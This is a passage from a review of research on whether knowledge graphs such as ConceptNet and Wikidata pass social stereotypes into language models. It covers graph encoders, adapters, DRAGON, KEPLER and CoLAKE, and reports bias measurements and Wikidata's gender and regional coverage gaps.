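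The structural measures also treat each relation separately, so they count a change of label as a change of structure even when the same two concepts remain linked. This matters for stereotypes because the learned replacement could turn (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) into (lawyer, AtLocation, dishonest), which is nonsense but still links "lawyer" directly to "dishonest".

Raman and colleagues also asked three people to judge the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily, using 30 correctly answered questions from each test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relevance of the CommonsenseQA paths averaged 0.08 with the original graph and 0.12 after the learned replacement. The judges barely agreed (a kappa of 0.19), but they evidently found few relevant paths even with the original graph. An auditor therefore can't rely on the path the system weighted most to tell whether a stereotype caused an answer.

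### Encoders that ignore the names of concepts

*GNN is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested which weights the encoders KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN could do without. All three could do without the layers that read the concepts' vectors, and QA-GNN could also do without the layer that reads its relevance scores. The layers that read the types of links were hard to remove. The result for relevance scores is surprising because QA-GNN's developers had found that the scores added 2 points on questions with large subgraphs. Removing the layer may have lowered accuracy on those questions without noticeably changing the average.

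Wang and colleagues then built an encoder that does little more than count links. It gives each link a number between 0 and 1, which depends only on the relation and on whether each end comes from the question, the answer or elsewhere. It then passes over the subgraph twice, each time adding each concept's total to the numbers on its links and summing those numbers to get new totals. The final total for a central point, which represents the question and answer together, is the graph's score for that answer. The system adds this score to the language model's.

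Jiang and colleagues reached a similar design after experiments on QA-GNN. They removed its language model, so the graph network had to answer alone, and reduced each concept's vector to a single number. Accuracy did not decline, but it fell considerably when they randomly deleted many of the links.

Their own encoder looks at every path of one or two links from a concept in the question to a concept in the answer. It replaces the concepts' names with their roles, so a path might become "question, RelatedTo, other, Causes, answer". A small network gives each type of path $p$ a value $x_p$, and the encoder multiplies this by $f_p$, the number of such paths:

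$$S_{\text{graph}} = g\Big(\sum_p f_p\, x_p\Big), \qquad S = S_{\text{text}} + S_{\text{graph}}$$

Here $g$ is another small network that keeps the total within a reasonable range, and $S_{\text{text}}$ is the language model's score. The table compares the encoders, each paired with the same version of RoBERTa.

| Encoder | Weights in the encoder | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 64.8% |
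| QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 4,700 | 74.0% | 69.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

On CommonsenseQA's official test, the counter's lead over QA-GNN shrank to 0.1 points, so it is safer to treat the two as equal. An even simpler version, which counts each kind of link and passes the counts to a small network, scored 74.1 percent on the test in the table. The counter did best when it used only the concepts in the question and answer, without the concepts in between.

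The graph improved accuracy more when the system had fewer training questions. With a tenth of CommonsenseQA's training questions, RoBERTa scored 42.8 percent alone and 56.5 percent with the encoder from Jiang and colleagues. With all the training questions, the encoder added only about 5 points. If stereotypes transfer through an encoder, the effect may be larger in systems with little training data. On Social IQa, the encoder raised accuracy only from 78.3 to 78.9 percent, or about 12 questions out of 1,954, so ConceptNet helped little with questions about people.

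#### How a counter can pass on a stereotype

An encoder that does not use the names of concepts, such as the counter, can still pass on a stereotype, because the system has already used the names to retrieve the links. Suppose the question is why a client stopped trusting a lawyer, and one possible answer is "dishonest". In an invented version of the counter, the central point has links worth 0.5 each to "lawyer" and "dishonest", and the RelatedTo link between the two is worth 0.3. After two passes, the total for the central point is 2.6. If the question is about a baker instead, and ConceptNet has no link between "baker" and "dishonest", the total is 2.0. The answer "dishonest" therefore gets a higher score for the lawyer than for the baker.

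The counter cannot extend the stereotype to similar concepts. If ConceptNet linked "dishonest" to "lawyer" but not to "attorney", the link would not affect a question about an attorney, whereas an encoder that relied on concepts' vectors might treat the two words alike. When a model makes little use of concepts, transfer through a graph encoder is therefore less likely and mostly limited to questions for which the system retrieves the stereotyping link.

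These small encoders are also easier to audit. Jiang and colleagues point out that one can list the value of every type of path in advance. An auditor could use that list to calculate exactly how much a stereotyping link changes an answer's score.

### Random facts and unused facts

Some systems that insert facts into sentences also seem to gain little from the content of those facts. *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* replaced the triples matched to each sentence with randomly chosen ones, both when adapting the models to a task and when testing them. K-BERT's F1 score for finding medical terms was 94.0 with matched triples, 93.9 with random triples and 93.8 with random noise in place of the triples, compared with 92.5 for BERT without a graph. Results for four other systems were similar.

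The researchers suggest that the random facts helped by adding variety to the training examples. Doing better than a model without a graph is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the graph's facts. However, a smaller graph that they had cleaned and reorganised helped more than random facts. They also note that adding facts during pre-training, which is earlier and more expensive, has had some success.

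Hou, Fu and Sachan (2022), in *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?*, estimated which individual triples two models had absorbed from encyclopaedic graphs. They compared each model's representations before and after it received the graph, and trained a small graph network to reproduce the change. They counted a triple as absorbed if the network's reliance on the corresponding link exceeded a chosen threshold. Fewer than 30 percent of the triples met this criterion, and removing the rest did not affect the models' performance.

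ERNIE absorbed knowledge better for entities with many links in its graph, and K-Adapter for those with few. If this also holds for ConceptNet, the choice of method could affect which groups' stereotypes reach a model. A method like ERNIE's would favour triples about groups that the graph mentions often.

### Training models on ConceptNet's content

#### Adapters

The evidence that models learn from ConceptNet is stronger when researchers train them on its content. Lauscher, Majewska and colleagues (2020), in *Common Sense or World Knowledge?*, added adapters to BERT, which are small extra layers that researchers can train while leaving the original weights unchanged. If $X$ is the set of vectors for the words in a sentence, an adapter computes

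$$\text{Adapter}(X) = X + f(XW_d + b_d)\,W_u + b_u$$

The matrix $W_d$ compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 64, $f$ is a simple non-linear function, and $W_u$ expands the result back to 768. The vectors $b_d$ and $b_u$ are adjustable offsets. Because the adapter adds its output to $X$, what BERT learned from text remains available.

One set of adapters was trained on the English sentences of Open Mind Common Sense. The other was trained on about 34.6 million sentences, made by following random chains of 30 links through ConceptNet and writing each link as a sentence. In one example from the paper, "alcoholism causes stigma" leads to "stigma is used in the context of christianity". The second link presumably records that "stigma" has a special religious meaning, for marks resembling the wounds of Christ. After the sentence about alcoholism, it seems to associate Christianity with social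 disgrace.

The table shows the average GLUE score and the results for three kinds of question in GLUE's diagnostic section, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The last three columns use a correlation measure on which 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| Model | GLUE average | World knowledge | Named entities | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.1 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 29.0 |
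| Open Mind, 25,000 training steps | 75.0 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 28.5 |
| Open Mind, 100,000 steps | 75.3 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| ConceptNet, 50,000 steps | 75.5 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 25.6 |
| ConceptNet, 100,000 steps | 74.6 | 25.6 | 36.5 | 24.4 |

The GLUE average hardly changed, but scores for world knowledge and named entities roughly doubled in several versions. Many of these questions need facts in ConceptNet, such as that Stockholm is part of Sweden or that a roadster is a car. The adapters made BERT slightly worse at the "common sense" questions, which mostly need a different kind of reasoning. One example is whether a person whose jokes reveal their character would be known to anyone who believed the jokes, which can't be answered from any single link in ConceptNet.

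Lauscher and colleagues did not train adapters on a scrambled ConceptNet, so they can't rule out that any training on short factual sentences would have helped. The scores also varied with the length of training. But the gains appeared mainly where ConceptNet contains the relevant facts, which is hard to explain if the adapters learned only a style of sentence.

#### DRAGON

Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues trained a model called DRAGON on text and ConceptNet together (*Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, 2022). They started from RoBERTa and added layers that pass information in both directions between the text and a retrieved subgraph. Each training example paired a passage from a collection of online books with a subgraph of up to 200 concepts. The model had to predict hidden words in the passage and hidden links in the subgraph.

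For a hidden link $(h, r, t)$, the model computes a score $\phi$ from its vectors for the two concepts and the relation. It compares the real triple with $n = 128$ false ones, $(h', r, t')$, and training tries to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{link}} = -\log \sigma\big(\phi(h,r,t)\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(h',r,t')} \log \sigma\big(\phi(h',r,t')\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts a score into a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores of real triples and lowers those of false ones. If the hidden link is (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest), a false triple might be (baker, RelatedTo, dishonest). Training would then directly reward the model for associating dishonesty more with lawyers than with bakers.

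The researchers compared DRAGON with a RoBERTa model they trained for just as long on the same books, but without a graph. Comparing DRAGON with GreaseLM, which has the same structure but uses the graph only when adapting to a task, helps isolate the effect of joint training.

| Test | RoBERTa | GreaseLM | DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 68.7% | 74.2% | 76.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 64.9% | 66.9% | 72.0% |
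| RiddleSense | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.3% |
| HellaSwag | 82.3% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| Social IQa | 75.9% | 75.5% | 76.8% |

On the nine commonsense tests, DRAGON scored on average about 4.4 points higher than RoBERTa, with the smallest gain, 0.9 points, on Social IQa. Predicting links was important, since a version trained only to predict words scored 67.2 percent on OpenBookQA, close to GreaseLM. Another version received the triples as sentences and scored 74.7 percent on CommonsenseQA and 70.1 percent on OpenBookQA. This version kept most of the gain over RoBERTa, so a model can evidently benefit from ConceptNet without a graph encoder.

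DRAGON provides better evidence than the adapter experiment that models use the graph's content, because its baseline was trained on the same extra text. But the researchers did not train a version on a scrambled graph, so part of the gain could come from training to predict links, regardless of what the links mean.

### Why accuracy can hide a change in bias

These results can be consistent with those for graph encoders because the methods differ. A graph encoder works beside a language model, and the system can learn to give it little weight, whereas training on triples changes how the model itself processes language. *Neuro-symbolic Architectures for Context Understanding* (2020) describes a similar contrast: giving BERT access to retrieved facts did no harm even when the facts suited the task poorly, but training it on a collection of facts moved its weights strongly towards that collection.

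An encoder may also add little because the language model already makes many of the same connections. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) examined BERT's attention weights without giving it a graph. In its best attention component, the answer's concept was linked most strongly to the matching concept in the question 46.8 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent by chance. The average component did so only 12.4 percent of the time. The connections shared by the model and the graph probably include some stereotypes, in which case removing them from the graph would leave them in the model.

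We can therefore learn little from the scrambling experiments about models trained on triples written as sentences, such as COMET and the story generator. *ConceptNet infused DialoGPT for Underlying Commonsense Understanding and Reasoning* (2022) describes another model of this type, a conversation model with adapters trained on ConceptNet. Its developers put a special marker before each triple so that the model could distinguish triples from ordinary text. This might keep some of the triples' influence out of conversations, but that would need testing.

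Average accuracy is also a poor way to detect transferred bias. If a share $w_g$ of the questions concern group $g$, and accuracy on those questions changes by $\Delta_g$, the overall change is

$$\Delta = \sum_g w_g\, \Delta_g$$

Suppose that 12 of 1,241 questions are about lawyers, and a stereotype makes the model answer six of them wrongly. Accuracy on questions about lawyers falls by 50 points, but overall accuracy falls by only half a point. That is less than the standard deviation of QA-GNN's results on CommonsenseQA between training runs, which was 0.92 points. Overall accuracy might not change at all if the graph also helped the model answer six other questions correctly.

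Wang and colleagues found that two runs of the same counter had only 69 percent of correct answers in common. If the 69 percent is a share of all the questions, each run was right on about 5 percent that the other got wrong, even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

Crowd workers wrote CommonsenseQA's questions around concepts that ConceptNet links, so a stereotyping link could lead a model to the answer marked correct and raise its accuracy. Tests that don't require the graph's facts can show little or no change after a model is trained on them. *Align, Mask and Select* (2019) reports that BERT's GLUE scores stayed about the same or rose slightly after commonsense training, and suggests that the tasks may not need such knowledge.

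*An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models* (2023) used adapters to reduce models' social bias by training them on text with the words for groups swapped. It measured this bias separately from the models' linguistic and factual knowledge. If a small adapter can reduce bias, one trained on ConceptNet could plausibly increase it. Adapters are still relevant, since Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list them among the efficient ways to add a graph's knowledge to an existing model.

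### An experiment that would settle the question

The clearest test would swap stereotypes between groups. Researchers would make a copy of ConceptNet in which every stereotyping triple about lawyers is about bakers instead, and vice versa. Both graphs would have the same number of links and the same mixture of pleasant and unpleasant words. Researchers would then train one copy of a model on each graph and ask both the same questions about lawyers and bakers.

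Let $d$ be the percentage of questions about a group for which the model chooses a dishonest explanation. The effect of the triples is

$$T = \big[d(\text{lawyer}) - d(\text{baker})\big]_{\text{original}} - \big[d(\text{lawyer}) - d(\text{baker})\big]_{\text{swapped}}$$

Suppose the model trained on the original graph chooses a dishonest explanation for 40 percent of questions about lawyers and 20 percent of those about bakers. After training on the swapped graph, it does so for 34 and 26 percent. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 8, so $T$ is 12. If the triples had no effect, both gaps would be about 20 points and $T$ would be near zero, regardless of how biased the model was against lawyers before training.

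The swap shows whether the content of the triples matters, but not whether training on ConceptNet makes a model more biased overall. To test that, researchers would still need copies of the model trained on harmless triples and others trained on ConceptNet with the stereotyping triples removed. They should also run the whole experiment with both adapters and a graph encoder, since the results may differ between the two.

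A general bias test could reveal effects on other groups. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) and StereoSet both contain pairs of sentences, one more stereotyping than the other. Crowd workers who checked samples of both accepted 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs examples and 62 percent of the StereoSet examples, so CrowS-Pairs is probably the better choice. The questions about lawyers and bakers would still be needed, because a general test may not include the stereotypes that the researchers swapped.

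The adapter version should take fairly little computing and programming, because Lauscher and colleagues used a small version of BERT and published their code. Each run of DRAGON, by contrast, took seven days on eight high-end processors. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment for either method. The closest is still the retraining of COMET without polarized triples, which was not compared with an untrained base model or with random deletions. Jiang and colleagues did not attempt a full analysis of bias, but they thought it worth investigating whether combining graphs with language models could reduce bias.

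## Wikidata and the bias of models trained on it

Wikidata is an encyclopedic graph rather than a commonsense one, and its triples record facts such as where a particular person was born. It is relevant here because Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, compared the bias of a language model with that of two versions trained on the graph, a comparison most research on ConceptNet lacks. On average, stereotyping hardly changed on two of their three measures, and on the third it rose in one model and fell in the other. The changes were more consistent for particular types of bias, as both graph-trained models were less biased about gender and slightly more biased about race.

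### Who has an entry in Wikidata

Volunteers and automated programs have been building Wikidata since 2012. According to the studies that Kraft and Usbeck reviewed, about 70 percent of the people in it were male, about 20 percent were female, and less than 1 percent were neither. About 10 percent had no stated gender. In *Quantifying the Gap*, Zhang and Terveen (2021) also put the share of women below 22 percent.

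A more recent count, by Kraft and Soulier, is from October 2022, and *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) reports another that used data from August 2026.

| Data | People | Women | Men | Gender not stated | Women, if gender is stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies reviewed in 2022 | not given | 20% | 70% | 10% | 22% |
| October 2022 | 10.2 million | 19.5% | 60.1% | 20.4% | 24.5% |
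| August 2026 | 6.5 million | 23.0% | 57.2% | 19.7% | 28.7% |

The fall in the male share from 70 to 60 percent is mostly due to the growing number of entries with no stated gender. The last column is a better guide and suggests slow progress. But Kronk's 28.7 percent amounts to about 1.5 million women, whereas Kraft and Soulier counted almost 2 million four years earlier. Wikidata is unlikely to have lost entries for half a million women, so Kronk's dataset probably omits many people. Some of the apparent progress could be due to which people it omits.

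Coverage is also uneven by region. Kronk found that Western Europe and North America account for about 53 percent of citizenship statements but only 14 percent of the world's population. Only 2.5 percent of the birthplaces that Kronk could classify were rural, compared with a global baseline of 27.4 percent. The actual gap may be much smaller, because 508,270 people had birthplaces that Kronk could not classify, often for lack of coordinates. If all of those places were rural, the rural share would be about 24 percent.

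Some occupations are far more common in Wikidata than in life, and many have few women. In *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*, Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) found that the most common occupation was researcher, at about 20 percent. Kraft and Usbeck attribute this to reporting bias, people's tendency to write about the unusual. Radstok and colleagues say it is because much of the data came from sources that were easy to import, such as lists of authors of scientific papers. In Kronk's data, women make up 11.2 percent of physicists and 10.1 percent of mathematicians, but 81.4 percent of nurses.

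Missing statements can be even more misleading than missing people. Only 0.23 percent of the people in Kronk's data have a stated sexual orientation, and about three-quarters of those are not heterosexual, evidently because editors seldom record that someone is heterosexual. A program that generalised from the stated cases would classify most people as gay, lesbian or bisexual, but if it treated every blank as "heterosexual", it would classify almost nobody that way.

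### From an accurate record to a prediction

Janowicz, Yan and colleagues, in *Debiasing Knowledge Graphs*, showed how a program can draw a doubtful rule from accurate facts. They took all the popes, US five-star generals and US presidents from DBpedia, added the fact that each was male, and ran a program that looks for rules in graphs. In its simplest form, the confidence of a rule such as "if X is a US president, X is male" is

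$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{number of presidents who are male}}{\text{number of presidents}}$$

This value is 1 for presidents, popes and five-star generals because the data contain no counterexamples. The three rules hold for different reasons. Popes are male by definition. The rank of five-star general is no longer in use, so the rule describes a closed list. Women are allowed to become president, but none has done so. The program cannot distinguish these cases because the triples do not include the reasons.

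A more cautious formula would not help much. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary case of each kind, so after 45 male presidents it would give a 1 in 47 chance that the next is a woman. This forecasts who will be president based only on past presidents, so a system cannot use it to determine who *can* be president.

Many systems learn from a graph by turning it into vectors. In TransE, a common method, each person, occupation and relation has a vector, and training adjusts them so that the person's vector plus the relation's vector is close to the occupation's vector. The model can then rank people by how likely they are to have an occupation, including people whose occupation is missing from the graph. Radstok and colleagues trained TransE on a small part of Wikidata and looked at the 100 people it ranked highest for each of five occupations. They then added women from the full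 graph to make the data more balanced and retrained the model.

| Occupation | Women in original data | Women in predictions | Women in balanced data | Women in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| Writer | 24.8% | 25.3% | 34.7% | 74.7% |
| Actor | 57.1% | 61.6% | 56.7% | 66.7% |
| Football player | 0.9% | 2.0% | 49.5% | 91.9% |
| Physicist | 1.8% | 2.0% | 26.5% | 44.0% |

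With the original data, the predictions were close to the data and leaned slightly towards women. This supports the researchers' view that the bias comes from the data, not the model. Kraft and Usbeck cite another study in which TransE amplified the gender differences in Wikidata, so whether a model amplifies them probably depends on the data and the measure.

The balanced data produced a new distortion. Women made up about half of the football players but 92 percent of the predictions. Radstok and colleagues had deliberately added women whose facts were of the same kinds as those already in the data, and perhaps this made them look unusually typical of their occupations. Whatever the cause, balancing the number of men and women in a graph does not guarantee that a model trained on it will treat them equally.

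### Whether a graph should be accurate or fair

Kraft and Usbeck object to using even an accurate graph as a basis for inference, because predictions based on historical facts help preserve old inequalities. They would prefer a basis that reflects the world as it should be.

People consult an encyclopedic graph to find out what happened, so adding an invented woman to the list of presidents would mislead anyone asking who had held the office. It is also unclear who should decide what a fair graph would contain. Janowicz and colleagues warn that social norms differ between countries and that methods for removing bias could also be used for censorship and manipulation. Radstok and colleagues would leave the decision to someone who knows the subject and the purpose of the data.

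Kraft and Usbeck conclude that graphs may be suitable for recording historical facts but not for inferring human attributes. A developer could satisfy both sides by keeping the list of presidents and preventing the system from using gender to predict eligibility. This is feasible in a program that looks up triples and applies separate rules, but much harder in a language model, because the same weights store the facts and produce the predictions.

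The dispute also affects how researchers measure Wikidata's gender gap. Kronk compares the share of women with 50 percent, which makes women moderately under-represented. By that standard, Catholic priests are a severe case of bias, although the Church does not ordain women. Zhang and Terveen asked instead whether the gap came from Wikidata's editors or from inequality in the outside world, and found that entries about men and women were of similar quality. *Filling in the Blanks?* (Ripoll, Reeves and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on what Wikidata lacks, cites a finding that Wikidata reflects "real-world gender diversity" while Wikipedia amplifies the bias. A graph can therefore record fairly well who became prominent and still be a poor basis for predicting who could become prominent.

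### How KEPLER and CoLAKE take in Wikidata

Kraft and Soulier tested whether such skews make a language model more biased. They compared a baseline, RoBERTa, which was trained on text alone, with KEPLER and CoLAKE, which both started as copies of RoBERTa and were then trained on Wikidata5M. Wikidata5M is a subset of Wikidata with about 4.6 million entities, a third of them people, and 21 million triples.

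Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, used the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia article to represent it. For a triple $(h, r, t)$, the model reads the descriptions of $h$ and $t$ and turns each into a vector, while the relation $r$ has a vector of its own. Training then reduces the sum of a graph error and a text error:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\gamma - d_r(h,t)\big) - \log \sigma\big(d_r(h',t') - \gamma\big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad d_r(h,t) = \lVert h + r - t \rVert_1$$

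The distance $d_r$ is small when the vectors fit together as in TransE. The first term rewards a small distance for a real triple, and the second rewards a large distance for a false one, $(h', r, t')$. The number $\gamma$ sets the boundary between small and large, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DRAGON's training. The text error comes from predicting hidden words in Wikipedia and a collection of books.

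Suppose nine out of ten mathematicians in the graph are men. Most of the descriptions that training moves towards "mathematician" will then contain "he", and the model might come to associate the pronoun with the occupation. This can happen even if no triple directly links men to mathematics.

*CoLAKE* (Sun, Shao and colleagues, 2020) instead puts the graph next to the text. When a Wikipedia sentence mentions Harry Potter, the system replaces his name with the corresponding Wikidata entity and attaches up to 15 randomly chosen facts about him, such as who his mother is. A matrix like K-BERT's limits which words and facts can influence each other directly. Training hides 15 percent of the words, entities and relations, and the model learns to predict them. Half of the time, training also leaves out the attached facts so that the model learns to identify an entity from the sentence alone.

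Both models therefore received additional Wikipedia text along with the graph, which makes it hard to attribute a change in bias to the triples. To separate the two effects on accuracy, KEPLER's developers trained a control version of RoBERTa on the same text without the graph. On TACRED, the test of relations between entities, the control had an F1 score of 70.2, compared with 70.7 for the original RoBERTa and 72.0 for KEPLER. Kraft and Soulier used the original RoBERTa as their baseline, although the control would have been better.

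### Stereotypes with and without the graph

The three stereotype measures work differently. SEAT compares the vectors of sentences. Let $X$ and $Y$ be sets of sentences about two groups, such as women and men, and $A$ and $B$ sets of sentences about two kinds of attribute, such as family and career. The score is

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y)}{\operatorname{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}, \qquad s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

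The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, so $s(w)$ is positive if a sentence is closer to the family attributes than to the career attributes. A score of zero means the model does not associate the two groups with different attributes.

CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs for which the model prefers the more stereotyping sentence, so 50 is ideal. StereoSet also includes nonsensical options, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys". Its overall score combines the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful option, $m$, with the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, $p$:

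$$\text{ICAT} = m \cdot \frac{\min(p,\, 100 - p)}{50}$$

The ideal score is 100. A model with $m = 90$ and $p = 60$ scores 72. If $m$ falls to 85 and $p$ stays the same, the score drops to 68, although the model prefers stereotypes as often as before. A lower ICAT score therefore does not always mean more stereotyping.

| Measure and ideal score | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE | Bias compared with RoBERTa |
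|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT, gender (0) | 0.940 | 0.789 | 0.329 | Lower in both |
| SEAT, race (0) | 0.307 | 0.374 | 0.340 | Slightly higher in both |
| SEAT, religion (0) | 0.127 | 0.890 | 0.332 | Higher in both |
| SEAT, average (0) | 0.458 | 0.684 | 0.334 | Higher in KEPLER, lower in CoLAKE |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (50) | 60.2 | 59.4 | 54.4 | Lower in both |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (50) | 63.6 | 64.9 | 64.5 | Slightly higher in both |
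| CrowS-Pairs, religion (50) | 60.0 | 50.5 | 58.1 | Lower in both |
| CrowS-Pairs, average (50) | 58.7 | 58.2 | 58.5 | About the same |
| StereoSet, gender (100) | 60.5 | 68.6 | 70.4 | Lower in both |
| StereoSet, race (100) | 68.9 | 64.0 | 65.1 | Higher in both |
| StereoSet, religion (100) | 62.9 | 68.3 | 69.8 | Lower in both |
| StereoSet, overall (100) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 66.5 | About the same or slightly higher |

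Kraft and Soulier describe these results as inconsistent and conclude that adding knowledge does not solve the bias problem. That is a fair reading of the averages. The CrowS-Pairs average could hide a change, because scores below 50 offset scores above it. But the three models also have similar average distances from 50 across the nine categories, at 9.3 points for RoBERTa, 8.7 for KEPLER and 9.8 for CoLAKE.

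The results for gender and race are more consistent than the averages suggest. All three measures show less gender bias but more racial bias in both graph-trained models, though some of the differences are small. The drop in gender bias is surprising because men outnumber women in the graph by about three to one. Skewed coverage evidently does not have to strengthen stereotypes. Gender bias may have fallen because the extra Wikipedia text diluted associations from the web pages in RoBERTa's original training data.

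The measures give conflicting results on religion. KEPLER is about seven times as biased as RoBERTa on SEAT, but its bias almost disappears on CrowS-Pairs. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so KEPLER's improvement there amounts to ten pairs. A study that used only one of these tests could have reported either that Wikidata greatly increased the model's bias about religion or that it almost eliminated it.

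### Gender gaps on factual questions

Kraft and Soulier also tested whether the models were as accurate about women as about men. They used fill-in-the-blank sentences based on Wikidata triples, such as "Dante was born in ___", for ten relations including birthplace, occupation and employer. For each relation, they divided the share of sentences about women that the models completed correctly by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 would mean equal accuracy.

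| Result | RoBERTa | KEPLER | CoLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about women | 12.7% | 13.1% | 13.8% |
| Correct answers about men | 19.4% | 18.8% | 21.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Average ratio, women to men | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

KEPLER reduced the gap a little by both measures. CoLAKE answered more questions correctly about each group but gained more points for men, so its gap in points widened while its average ratio improved slightly. Training on the graph mostly preserved a gap that RoBERTa already had.

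This gap is a different kind of bias from stereotyping, since a model can be less accurate about women without describing them unfairly. The gap could also come partly from default answers. If a model tends to output "politician" when it hasn't learned someone's occupation, it will be right more often about whichever group contains more politicians. Comparing men and women with the same correct answer would remove that effect.

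The graph may also have changed the models too little for a strong test. On the full set of Wikidata questions, accuracy rose from 22.0 percent for RoBERTa to 23.8 for KEPLER and 24.2 for CoLAKE. If the models absorbed only a small part of Wikidata's facts, they may have absorbed little of its bias too. Kraft and Soulier call their analysis preliminary and acknowledge that they tested few models, none of them recent.

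### Whose knowledge the graph contains

Kraft and Soulier argue more broadly that the word "knowledge" makes a graph sound neutral and hides whose knowledge it is. Developers often discuss bias as a problem of statistical models and treat graphs as a source of facts that could correct it. Drawing on feminist philosophy, Kraft and Soulier hold that people always know things from some social position, and that power affects whose claims others accept. They cite a 2023 report that 13 percent of active Wikimedia editors were women and 4 percent were gender-diverse. They also review research that found that other editors were more likely to undo women's contributions, especially early on, and that some women and LGBTQ editors had received threats.

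They call the resulting harm "epistemic injustice", a term from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. It occurs when prejudice makes people give a speaker less credibility than she deserves, or when a group lacks shared concepts for its experience, as women did before "sexual harassment" had a name. On this view, an entry can be missing from Wikidata because of who was able to contribute, and training a model on the graph passes the omission on.

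This seems right about how a graph's contents depend on its contributors, but there is less evidence about developers' beliefs. That evidence comes partly from a 1993 study of AI engineers and from individual statements, such as a blog post describing graphs as "factual in nature", and Kraft and Soulier say that newer research is needed. Their experiments cannot show what developers believe about knowledge, because a model can keep its biases whatever those beliefs are.

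The main defence of graphs is that people can inspect and correct them much more easily than a model's weights. Kronk's program analysed the 6.5 million entries in about eight minutes on an ordinary computer. Wikidata can also store conflicting values, with sources and a note that a fact is disputed. This partly addresses an older criticism of Cyc, the hand-built graph, which could represent only one view of the world at a time.

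Editors have also closed some gaps. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 5,825 biology professors at leading US research universities. Until 2018, the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25 percent more likely. Members of Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes about women, created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. The women with biographies had fewer publications and citations than the men with them, which suggests that the standard for inclusion is now higher for men. Some people will see this as overdue compensation and others as a new bias, so editors can change a graph and still disagree about whether it is fair.

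Corrections also take effect only where someone applies them. In 2018, Google's search results wrongly listed Omar Khadr, a former Guantanamo Bay detainee, among Canadian soldiers. Radstok and colleagues trace the mistake to a script that had added data to Wikidata. The mistake reappeared twice after the first correction, and Google eventually had to intervene manually. Corrections take even longer to reach language models. KEPLER's graph dates from July 2019, so an entry that editors added for a woman in 2020 won't affect the model until someone retrains it on newer data.

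### What applies to commonsense graphs

Researchers could make the same comparison with ConceptNet. They should use several bias tests, since a graph could reduce one kind of bias and increase another.

The finding that gender bias fell is less transferable to commonsense graphs such as ConceptNet. Wikidata's skew comes mainly from which individuals it includes, and a model has to generalise from them to learn a stereotype. ConceptNet contains generalisations about groups, including the polarized statements that the 2021 audit counted, so a model can learn a stereotype from a single triple. KEPLER also gained little common sense from training on Wikidata. Wang and colleagues found that KEPLER beat their text-only control on nearly every set of factual questions, but not on the set based on ConceptNet.

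The remedies differ too. Editors can make Wikidata more representative by adding women it omits, and they can check a disputed birthplace against a source. Neither remedy works for (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest). Adding (lawyer, RelatedTo, honest) would not cancel it, because a system could still retrieve both.

Kraft and Soulier knew of only one other study that had measured how adding a graph affects a language model's bias, *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?*, which used ConceptNet and a commonsense subset of Wikidata. They report that a small model trained on ConceptNet described Afghans and Indians more negatively than average, and teachers and doctors more positively. They also report that bias increased with the size of the graph. Because the study compared only these two graphs, the difference could be due to what ConceptNet contains rather than its size.

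## Large language models that read graph facts at answer time

Many current systems search a graph for relevant triples, write them into a prompt and ask a large language model to answer from them. In experiments, adding stereotyped sentences to the prompt usually made models' answers more biased, even when the models had safety training. Adding ordinary documents had mixed effects. As of December 2026, no published experiment of this kind appears to have used ConceptNet or ATOMIC, so most of the evidence comes from models that read documents.

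### From a question to a prompt

*STEM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system. One example question asks for the stadium of the team whose mascot is Clutch the Bear. A language model first splits the question into two simple statements, "X's mascot is Clutch the Bear" and "X's arena stadium is Y". A second step rewrites these as triples with the graph's relation names, because a search for the user's wording might find nothing. The system then looks for connected triples that fit this pattern, writes them as text and puts them in the prompt with the question.

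Reading graph facts at answer time can greatly improve a model's accuracy. On WebQSP, a set of factual questions, GPT-4o's first answer was correct 61.8 percent of the time without the graph and 90.9 percent with STEM. On a harder set, accuracy rose from 38.2 to 74.1 percent.

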